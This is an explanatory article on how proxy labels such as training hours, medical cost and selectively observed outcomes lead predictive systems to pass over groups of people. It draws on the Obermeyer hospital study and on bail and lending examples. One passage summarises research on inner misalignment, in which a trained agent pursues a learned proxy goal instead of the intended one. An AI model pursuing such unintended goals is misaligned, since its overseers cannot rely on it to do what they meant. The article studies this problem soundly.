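# How optimising systems learn harmful proxy objectives from human data

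## What a proxy objective is and how it can shut people out

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people use to steer a computer system when they cannot measure what they want. A hospital looking for the patients who most need extra care may use last year's medical bills, and a university looking for applicants who will thrive may use grade averages, because no database records need or thriving. The system learns from records of what people did, bought, decided and said. Those records often come from institutions that treated some people worse than others, and a system that reproduces them faithfully can continue to pass over the same people.

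Social scientists have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists. They call an unobservable quantity such as socioeconomic status a construct, and they try to spell out and test the assumptions that link it to something observable, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms researchers have found in automated systems come directly from a mismatch between a construct and its observable measure. One of their examples is American school districts that judge teachers by changes in students' test scores, although those scores depend on much besides the teacher. Another is COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

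### An employer with 250 training places

A hypothetical employer has 1,000 staff, 800 full-time and 200 part-time, and 250 training places to give away. A system's goal is what the people responsible for it want from it, and this employer wants the places to go to the people who would benefit most. Nobody can look up how much a person would benefit, so the employer's analysts train a system to predict how many hours of training each person took last year. They plan to offer places to the people with the highest predictions first. The system's objective is the measurable quantity it has to maximise or minimise, here the accuracy of those predictions. It is a proxy objective because it takes the place of a goal that the employer cannot measure.

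The system learns to predict the hours on file for each person, and this recorded outcome is called the label. The information the system receives about each person is called features, and here the features are department, job grade, years of service and shift code. They don't include contract type, but only part-time staff have the shift code for a two o'clock finish. This makes the code a stand-in feature, which reveals membership of a group even though nobody has recorded the group itself.

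Last year managers offered full-time staff 40 hours of courses and part-time staff 10. Suppose that a quarter of each group would benefit greatly from training, and that these people took 80% of the hours they were offered while everyone else took 30%.

| Staff | Number | Hours offered | Share taken up | Hours on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, would benefit greatly | 200 | 40 | 80% | 32 |
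| Full-time, would benefit little | 600 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Part-time, would benefit greatly | 50 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Part-time, would benefit little | 150 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

There are 250 places, and exactly 250 people would benefit greatly. Yet a system that predicts the recorded hours perfectly gives 200 places to the full-time staff who would benefit greatly and the other 50 to full-time staff who would not. The selection rate, the share of a group's members whom the system selects, is 31% for full-time staff and zero for part-time staff. A part-time employee would get a place only if the employer had at least 801.

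Ranking people by hours gives the right order within each group. It fails only in comparisons between groups, where someone with eight hours out of a possible ten ranks below someone with twelve out of a possible forty. This is label bias, a gap between the label and the goal that differs from one group to another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a condition under which a gap between the score a system optimises, *S*, and the value people intended, *H*, does no damage. If *S* = *aH* + *b*, with *a* positive and the same *a* and *b* for every option, then ranking by *S* gives the same order as ranking by *H*, however different the numbers look. In the training example, with the share taken up as the measure of benefit, *a* is 40 for full-time staff and 10 for part-time staff, and this difference causes all the harm.

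### Where the goal gets lost

The employer's plan can fail at three separate points, and each calls for a different repair.

Hours taken may be the wrong thing to predict, because even a perfectly accurate record of hours doesn't measure how much people benefited. Predicting hours more accurately won't fix this. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a similar case, in which past salary is used to measure "employee quality". Whatever made some salaries unfairly low then counts against the employees who received them. For courses, the fix is to predict a different outcome, perhaps the change in skills test scores from before to after each course.

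The recorded data can also differ from the objective. Suppose hours taken were the right thing to predict, but the log counts only courses that staff book through an office portal, while part-time staff learn mostly from a supervisor on the shop floor. The log might show two hours for someone who did eight. Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that purely random errors average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups do not. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from earlier research on self-reported height on dating sites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more, so an average over thousands of profiles is still wrong, by a different amount for each sex.

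They also cite a case with real losses, which Human Rights Watch reported from Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. The system measured income over a rolling one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. It was reasonable to consider monthly income, but the way the system measured it was faulty and needed fixing.

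The remaining gap is between the objective and what the system learned, since a trained system may track something else, called a learned proxy. In last year's data, the two o'clock finish always goes with low hours, so a system can predict well by relying on the shift code. If the employer later moves a full-time warehouse team to the early shift, their scores drop even though they take as many hours as before. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem using a maze. During training, every door is red, and a software agent earns a reward for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may reliably head for the red objects, because heading for doors and heading for red things led to the same reward in training.

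That paper also introduced two terms now common in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Outer misalignment is the gap between the programmers' goal and the objective they specified. Inner misalignment is the gap between that objective and the one the trained model pursues. Hubinger and colleagues apply "inner" only where the trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They note that ordinary image classifiers generally don't do this. A model that predicts training hours wouldn't either. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, also defines inner alignment more loosely, as whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given. By that definition, the shift-code failure is inner misalignment. There is no separate term for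 faulty records in this scheme. If the objective is to match whatever the log contains, an error in the log falls under outer misalignment.

The gaps can also accumulate when one system's learned proxy becomes the next system's objective. For example, chatbot developers often train a reward model on human judgements and then train another model to maximise the reward model's score.

The gap between goal and objective can also change once people start to act on the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper on British monetary management by the economist Charles Goodhart, in the volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. In the training example, managers who find out that hours count could book their favourites onto courses that nobody needs.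 How much worse a proxy becomes depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a system searches for options that score high on its objective. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse.

### Two things called a proxy

Researchers use the word "proxy" in two senses, and confusing them makes the literature hard to follow. A proxy can stand in for the goal, as hours of training do, or for group membership, as the shift code does.

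Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, fits both senses into one framework. A permissible proxy is a reasonable substitute for the outcome people care about, such as grades or employment at graduation when the real question is whether a student would thrive. An impermissible proxy is something the score should not predict, often race or gender. This second kind of proxy is a quantity that the score turns out to track, whereas a stand-in feature is an input. The two are connected, because a score that uses postcode as an input may track race.

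A proxy for group membership can also help organisations check whether a system treats racial groups alike. They often have no record of anyone's race, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes how they use correlated features instead. Meta, for instance, has predicted race from zip codes with US census data to measure racial fairness, according to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022). But the same paper shows that such measurements can be too low. When race was inferred from last names, the measured disparity between groups could be 0.02 while the true figure was above 0.10.

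The employer's system contains both sorts of proxy. Full-time staff took 17 hours on average and part-time staff 4.25, so the shift code is very useful for predicting hours, but it is useless for predicting benefit because a quarter of each group would benefit greatly. The shift code, a stand-in feature, gets its weight from hours, the biased label. Two of Coston's historical cases look much the same. An Amazon recruiting tool penalised applications from women's colleges, and an admissions program at St George's Medical School learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

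Testing the system against its own label would not expose any of this, because the predictions match the recorded hours perfectly. They are also calibrated for hours, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. But a cut-off at ten hours would sort the whole staff by contract type without error. Coston warns that the usual evaluations can approve a system that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its intended purpose, as they would here.

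### When an inaccurate measure becomes a harmful one

Every proxy makes mistakes, and most of them are just mistakes. Compare the employer's system with a sloppy one that has nothing to do with contract type and misses 50 of the 250 deserving people at random each year. Both waste 50 places. The sloppy system passes over about 40 full-time and 10 part-time employees, and any one of the 250 has a one-in-five chance of missing out, or one in 25 of missing out two years running. Under the hours-based system the same 50 part-time employees miss out every year, for as long as managers make the same offers. Their exclusion even supplies the evidence for the next round, since people without training places log few hours. (This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from.)

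Each person who is refused sees only their own refusal, which looks like bad luck or a fair judgement. Only someone who can compare all 200 part-time staff with the other 800 can see the pattern.

Suppose one of them objects. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines a decision as normatively contestable when it differs from the one that the decision maker's own principles would require, given the true value of the property that nobody can observe. The refusal of a part-time employee who would benefit greatly fits this definition. To win the argument, she has to show that she would benefit, but the only evidence on file is the hours, which support the refusal. An explanation of the decision ("your predicted hours were low") would be true but wouldn't help her. The definition also takes the employer's principles as given. If the employer simply preferred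 full-time staff, she would have nothing to contest under it and would need an outside standard, such as the law.

### Low scores, missing records and people who do not count

Exclusion means denying identifiable people an opportunity, a service or a say. A system can exclude people by giving them a low score or by not scoring them at all. The part-time staff have scores, but rank near the bottom of the list. Agency workers on the same shop floor have no score because another firm holds their records, so they get no refusal that they could appeal against.

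People are often missing from data in this way. Suresh and Guttag point out that data from smartphone apps can under-represent older and poorer people, and that medical data on a condition may cover only the patients whose cases seemed serious enough for further screening. The medical case is an example of selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. The employer will have the same problem within a year. If it tests skills at the end of each course, it will have results for the 250 people who got places and none for the part-time staff, so it won't be able to find out from those results what it missed.

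These problems need different remedies, because collecting the missing records doesn't correct a biased label. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One has a smile detector that works badly on women, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a system that learned from human ratings of job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He collects many more records of women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones.

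An objective can also leave people out when their records are complete and accurate. Suppose the employer lets the system choose course dates as well, to maximise the total hours that staff attend, and it schedules every course on a Friday afternoon. Somebody has to cover the shop floor on Fridays. The objective doesn't include the burden on those staff, so a timetable that ruins their week scores as well as one that spreads the burden. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that an optimisation process can favour harmful actions without malfunctioning if its criterion leaves out their consequences. Better records of who covers which shift would not help the Friday staff until the employer included their burden in the objective or set a limit on it. Comparing selection rates would also miss them, since they may not have been candidates for a training place.

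## Choosing the outcome the system is trained to predict

The employer in the training example predicted hours of training because the hours were already on file. Analysts often choose labels for similar reasons. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turned vague ideas such as "healthcare need" into something a model could predict. The interviewees mostly made do with the data they had. They weighed validity (how well a label captures the intended idea) against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources needed and how easily other institutions could use the same definition.

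The interviewees were stricter about accuracy than about validity. One interviewee used a cut-off of 0.7 on the AUC, a standard accuracy measure, to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not.) No single number measures validity in this way, and several interviewees accepted flaws in it to keep a model simple or cheap. Another interviewee suggested predicting whether university applicants would go on to earn a grade average above 3.0, because other teams had used that label for admissions. The fifteen interviewees were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so we can't infer from them how common these habits are, but their accounts show how people can adopt a label without examining it.

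### A procedure in four steps

A more careful choice takes four steps, and the analysts can do most of the work before they train the final system.

1. Write down the goal in ordinary words before looking at the database. "Find the patients who most need extra care" is a goal. "Find high-risk patients" is not one yet, because it leaves open what they are at risk of.
2. List several candidate labels, including some that would take effort to collect.
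3. For each candidate, write down what could separate it from the goal, and for which people the gap would be widest.
4. Train a system on each of several candidates, using the same people and the same features. Select the same number of top scorers from each and compare who they are.

A thought experiment called the "Oracle Test" helps with step 3. It involves imagining that a model predicts the label with perfect accuracy, then asking what worries would remain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the test, which comes from earlier work on child welfare. The employer's system fails it because even perfect forecasts of training hours gave every place to full-time staff.

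Step 4 works even when nobody can observe the goal. If two labels both look reasonable but lead the system to select different people, choosing between them decides who gets help, and the people responsible should make that choice knowingly.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

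*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial system at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can seldom see more than such a system's outputs, but this team had its inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

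The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in death rates, and that the difference in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

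The software was nevertheless predicting cost, as its makers had trained it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, so a fairness test that checked them against cost would have found little wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns of the same problem when companies test hiring software only against the label they chose.

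The explanation is that the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Comparing average costs without adjusting for health would have shown the reverse, because Black patients in the sample were sicker. They averaged 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and cost $8,442 a year against $7,540.

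Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. In the sample, Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

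### What the simulated correction means

To estimate how many people the software passed over, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared White patients just above the enrolment threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the White patient was healthier, until the patients near the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

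The simulation measures the size of the problem, but a health system should not expect a new label to produce the same result, because the simulation compares patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which no system can know in advance. The exact figure is also widely cited but less certain than that suggests. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, an undated set of talk slides by Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, gives 36.1% for what looks like the same exercise. By either figure, the Black share would at least double.

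### How a gap in spending becomes a gap in illness

A little algebra shows why accurate predictions led to this result. Suppose each unit of need adds *a* dollars to a White patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient with the same need costs *d* dollars less:

White patients: cost = *a* × need

Black patients: cost = *a* × need − *d*

Suppose too that the software predicts cost perfectly, so that a patient's score *S* equals their cost. A White patient with score *S* then has a need of *S*/*a*, and a Black patient with the same score has a need of (*S* + *d*)/*a*. Their needs differ by *d*/*a* at every score.

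If *a* is $2,000 for each chronic condition and *d* is $1,800, close to the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues measured, then *d*/*a* is 0.9 of a condition. If the threshold is a predicted cost of $8,000, a White patient with four conditions reaches it exactly, but a Black patient with the same number scores $6,200 and falls below it. Because conditions are counted in whole numbers, the Black patient needs a fifth to reach the threshold, which brings the score to $8,200.

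The result is close to the observed gap of one condition, but partly by luck. Patients in the top 5% of scores cost more than $34,000 a year, far more than $2,000 a condition would produce, so a straight line fits the sickest patients badly. The shortfall might also be proportional rather than fixed. If each condition added $1,600 to a Black patient's cost and $2,000 to a White patient's, a score of $8,000 would mean five conditions for a Black patient and four for a White patient, and a score of $16,000 would mean ten and eight. We can't tell from the gap at a single threshold whether the shortfall is fixed or proportional.

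The algebra assumes perfect prediction, and the gap depends on that assumption. If the software instead received only the number of conditions, and a tenth of patients at every level of illness were Black, its best prediction for anyone with four conditions would be $8,000 minus a tenth of $1,800, or $7,820. Black and White patients with the same number of conditions would get the same score, even though the label was still cost. The spending gap affects the ranking through features that help predict cost beyond what illness explains, such as last year's bills.

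*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compared two models trained to predict cost from a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size tested, using the smaller model would have enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The smaller model was better at identifying patients who would be ill because the extra features mostly helped the larger one predict cost rather than illness.

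### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues also carried out the fourth step of the procedure. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital data and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. None of them used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

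| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the system to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.1%, while its share of chronic conditions rose by about 40%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the programme's purpose.

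In the first three columns, each model does reasonably well on the outcomes it wasn't trained on, so most analysts would have found any of the three labels defensible. The models differ greatly only in the last column, which describes who was selected. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias, and this table illustrates why.

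An illness label also has flaws. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical records under-report illness among people who receive poor care or struggle to get any. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes datasets that record untested patients as healthy. A count of diagnosed conditions can therefore miss some of the same people that a cost label misses. If Black patients in this hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true gap in illness was wider than one condition.

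### What doctors and the manufacturer corrected

Doctors could also enrol patients who scored below the threshold for automatic enrolment. A doctor who knew that a patient was sicker than the score indicated could therefore make up for a score that was too low, and health systems might hope that doctors do this often.

Doctors' review did very little to correct the bias here. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Simulating random enrolment at the same rate for each score gave 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%, and would have covered 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.3% for the real enrolment. These simulations leave out practical limits on who could join, such as which practice a patient attended, but they suggest that a doctor's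 review is a weak safeguard when the list of patients comes from a biased label.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the rest of the system, and the excess fell to 7,758.

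The paper correctly calculates this as a reduction of 84%, though Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked at the time, reported 86% in its account of the research. The paper describes the work as a first experiment, with improvements planned for a later version of the product. It does not report the effect on patients of using a corrected version.

### Other ways for a label to mislead

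A label that measures the wrong thing for some people is one example of what Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call target variable bias, which is any systematic difference between a label and the outcome that decision makers care about. They identify five sources of it in their framework for software that helps people make decisions.

They draw the process as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. *Y*\* is the outcome of interest, which nobody observes, and *Y* is its recorded substitute. *X* is the set of features available to the software, and *Z* is whatever a human decision maker knows that the software does not, such as what a patient mentions in an appointment. Both *X* and *Z* influence past decisions, *D*, which in many settings then influence *Y*\* and *Y*.

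| Source of bias | How it arises | Example in the care programme |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | *Y* differs systematically from *Y*\* | Equally sick patients run up different costs |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | A nurse kept a patient out of hospital, so the record makes the patient look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The record shows the outcome of only one of the possible decisions | Nobody knows how an enrolled patient would have fared without a place |
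| Selection bias | *X* or *Z* influenced past decisions | Doctors enrolled some kinds of patient more often, so outcomes under the programme mostly describe them |
| Confounding | Something in *Z* influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor enrolled a patient who seemed to be getting worse, which the claims data did not show |

Measurement error can occur even in tasks where the decision has no effect on the outcome, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal. The other four arise only where decisions affect outcomes. A care programme does affect outcomes, and it can move *Y* and *Y*\* in opposite directions, because enrolment can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks for such effects and ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

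The framework also separates two tasks that analysts tend to treat as one. A measurement model defines how to estimate *Y*\* from recorded data. A prediction model then estimates that quantity for new people from their features. Analysts can test the prediction model by comparing its output with records they held back from training, but they can't test the measurement model this way because there are no records of *Y*\*. Every predictive system has a measurement model, even if nobody wrote it down. In the care programme, the measurement model was that need equals cost.

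Evidence for a measurement model has to come from elsewhere. The central question is construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the unobservable thing it is supposed to capture. This is separate from reliability, which is whether the measurement gives consistent results. Insurance bills record spending precisely and consistently, so cost can be very reliable and still be an invalid measure of need.

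Evidence for construct validity includes whether a measurement correlates with other outcomes that experts link to the same construct, and not with conceptually distinct ones. Analysts can train a model on one label and test it against several others, which Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. In the hospital study, which they list as an example, cost passed that test fairly well for patients as a whole, so analysts also need to repeat the comparison for each group and look at who is selected.

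When no better label exists, analysts can use a sensitivity analysis to find how wrong the label would have to be before a conclusion fails. In the algebra above, analysts who did not know *d* could try $500, $1,000 and $1,800. With *a* at $2,000, the extra illness required would be a quarter, a half and nine-tenths of a condition. If even a quarter of a condition would be unacceptable, they can reject the label without knowing the exact value of *d*.

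### Whether cost was a legitimate aim

The manufacturer could reply that predicting cost was not a mistake, because care management programmes exist partly to save money and it is reasonable to look for savings among the patients who will cost most. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, and it was also common. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

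The stated purpose of this software was to predict complex health needs, so cost was a proxy. If a health system instead wants to find its most expensive patients, cost is the goal. There is then no label bias, and any dispute has to be about the goal. But a health system can't defend a cost label by pointing to savings while telling patients and doctors that the programme is for the sickest.

Even a health system interested only in savings had a better label available than total costs, and using it would have passed over fewer Black patients. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. The relevant saving is therefore in avoidable costs. The model trained on total costs captured 18.7% of these, hardly more than the 18.2% captured by the model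 trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5%, and the group it selected was 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the model trained on total costs.

### Need and benefit

A more serious objection is that neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which should be the basis for enrolment. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes decisions that require only a prediction from those that require knowing what an action will cause. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to predict rain, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether dancing causes rain. Enrolling a patient is more like the rain dance, because its purpose is to change the outcome.

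The programme might reduce one patient's chance of a hospital stay from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 10%. The second patient would benefit four times as much, but a label based on illness would rank the first patient higher because they are sicker and so have greater need.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most requires an estimate of what the programme would change for each one. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat sicker patients as the ones who should have had places. Their finding that patients with equal scores were not equally ill does not depend on this assumption, but their further claim that the programme passed over the people it could have helped most does depend on it.

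However, the objection does not support using cost as the label. A cost label relies on the same assumption about need and benefit, and it also adds a racial gap. If benefit rises with illness in the same way for both groups, ranking by cost passes over Black patients who would gain more than some of the White patients selected. If some people are too ill for the programme to help, neither ranking is reliable, and the health system needs to find out who benefits. The most direct way is to allocate some places at random among eligible patients and compare the outcomes of those who get a place with those who don't. Until that is done, an illness label is the better of two imperfect choices for a programme meant to help sick people.

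### What hospitals predict now

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government brief based on a national survey, reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among those hospitals, about 87% used the models to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, a task similar to that of the software Obermeyer and colleagues studied. That share rose nine percentage points from 2023, while the share using models for billing rose from 36% to 61%.

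The brief classifies models by use and does not record the outcome each one is trained to predict. "High-risk outpatients" could mean people likely to be expensive, to go into hospital or to become sicker, and the hospital study shows how much that choice matters. The figures therefore can't show whether health systems have moved away from predicting cost since 2019. A survey would have to record what each model predicts, and a hospital that buys its software may have to ask the supplier. Four in five hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic records. MedTech Dive reports that a federal rule now requires such companies to provide information about their decision support tools, including how they validated them and tried to reduce bias.

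In 2024, 57% of hospitals using predictive models said they had evaluated most or all of them for bias, up from 44%. But the Association of Health Care Journalists reports in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for outpatient follow-up and billing than models for clinical care. In the hospital study, the cost label caused harm in follow-up care. Even an evaluation of the follow-up model would have missed that harm if the evaluators took the label for granted.

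Predicting a diagnosis avoids the problem with predicting cost, but the training data then depend on who was diagnosed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines software that predicts acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Whether a patient had the syndrome is recorded only if someone decided to test them.

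## Checking what the historical record leaves out

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* points out that a doctor's decision to test a patient depends on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgement and the resources available. Someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and stays at home never appears in the hospital's records.

Every dataset about people depends on earlier decisions, and analysts can reconstruct many of them by asking who came to anyone's notice, who decided that, what they wrote down and who is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of American bail cases, in which a judge decides whether to set bail and how high, and the defendant then pays it or stays in jail. Courts' risk tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence, but only defendants who get out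 can do either. A defendant's savings therefore help determine whether he is in the training data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* lists similar gaps in child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

### What a system learns from selected people

These are all cases of selective labels, and a little notation shows what they do to a prediction. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded features, and *S* = 1 if an earlier decision let someone observe the outcome. A system trained on the record learns E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1], the average outcome among selected people with features *X*. A decision about a new person needs E[*Y* | *X*], the average among everyone with those features. If *p* is the share of such people who were selected, then

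E[*Y* | *X*] = *p* × E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1] + (1 − *p*) × E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 0]

The record contains nothing about the last average.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and their files show the same income, debts and credit history. A loan officer also asks each of them about their job, but the form has no box for the answer. Six hundred have secure jobs and a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other 400 have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. The officer lends only to the 600. The bank's data then contain 600 loans and 30 defaults, so a system trained on them predicts a 5% default rate for this kind of file. If the bank replaces the officer with the system and lends to the next 1,000 such applicants, 150 of them will default instead of the predicted 50.

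The bank might react by refusing everyone with a file like this. The 600 applicants with secure jobs, 570 of whom would have repaid, then lose loans the officer would have given them.

A million more past loans would only make the 5% figure more precise, and a test on loans held back from training wouldn't expose the error, because the officer chose those borrowers too. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from accepted people the naive solution. It studies the situation after the switch, when the system's own threshold determines whose repayments the bank sees.

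Without further assumptions, the bank can only put limits on the true default rate. The rate is 3% if none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 43% if all of them would have.

### Using the differences between judges

Medical statisticians described a version of this problem in 1983 as verification bias. Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) brought it into machine learning and proposed a way to evaluate a system despite the missing outcomes. The method, called contraction, relies on some people being more lenient than others when they make the same kind of decision.

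When a court assigns defendants to judges at random, analysts can compare a system with a judge without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. For example, Judge A sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900. Judge B sees another 1,000 and releases 800, of whom 72 miss their court date. To compare the system with Judge B, analysts start with the 900 people Judge A released, because they know whether those people missed their court date. They let the system pick the 100 riskiest and treat them as detained, which leaves 800. If 50 of these missed their court date, the system did better than Judge B at the same release rate.

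Judges differ enough for such comparisons. The economist Emily Leslie and her co-authors cite a New Jersey study from 1932, in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to him and the most lenient judge imprisoned 33.6%. But contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. In the example, it offers no evidence about releasing more than 90% of defendants, so it can't show whether Judge A jailed people who would have caused no trouble.

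In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions, where it is difficult to compare an algorithm with judges because the judges' own decisions generated the data. In a working-paper version, they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were a signal.

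A historical record can mislead a system more when the people who made the earlier decisions were good at their jobs. The bank's data were misleading because the loan officer's unrecorded question helped him predict who would repay. If he had instead gone by firm handshakes that revealed nothing about repayment, his 600 borrowers would have been as good as a random sample, and the record would have shown a default rate of about 15%.

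### Newer corrections and their assumptions

Many statistical corrections assume that outcomes are missing at random, which means that among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome. They also need overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of selection. When both conditions hold, analysts can reweight the data. If a bank lent to one in four applicants of some kind, each of those borrowers counts four times.

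In the loan example, reweighting leaves the default rate at 5%, because all 1,000 files look the same and each borrower gets the same weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reflects this limit, deriving exact answers under the two assumptions but only partial ones when the people deciding may have seen more than the algorithm does. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. Those decisions may depend on things staff noticed at the bedside but never recorded, so the usual assumptions are hard to defend.

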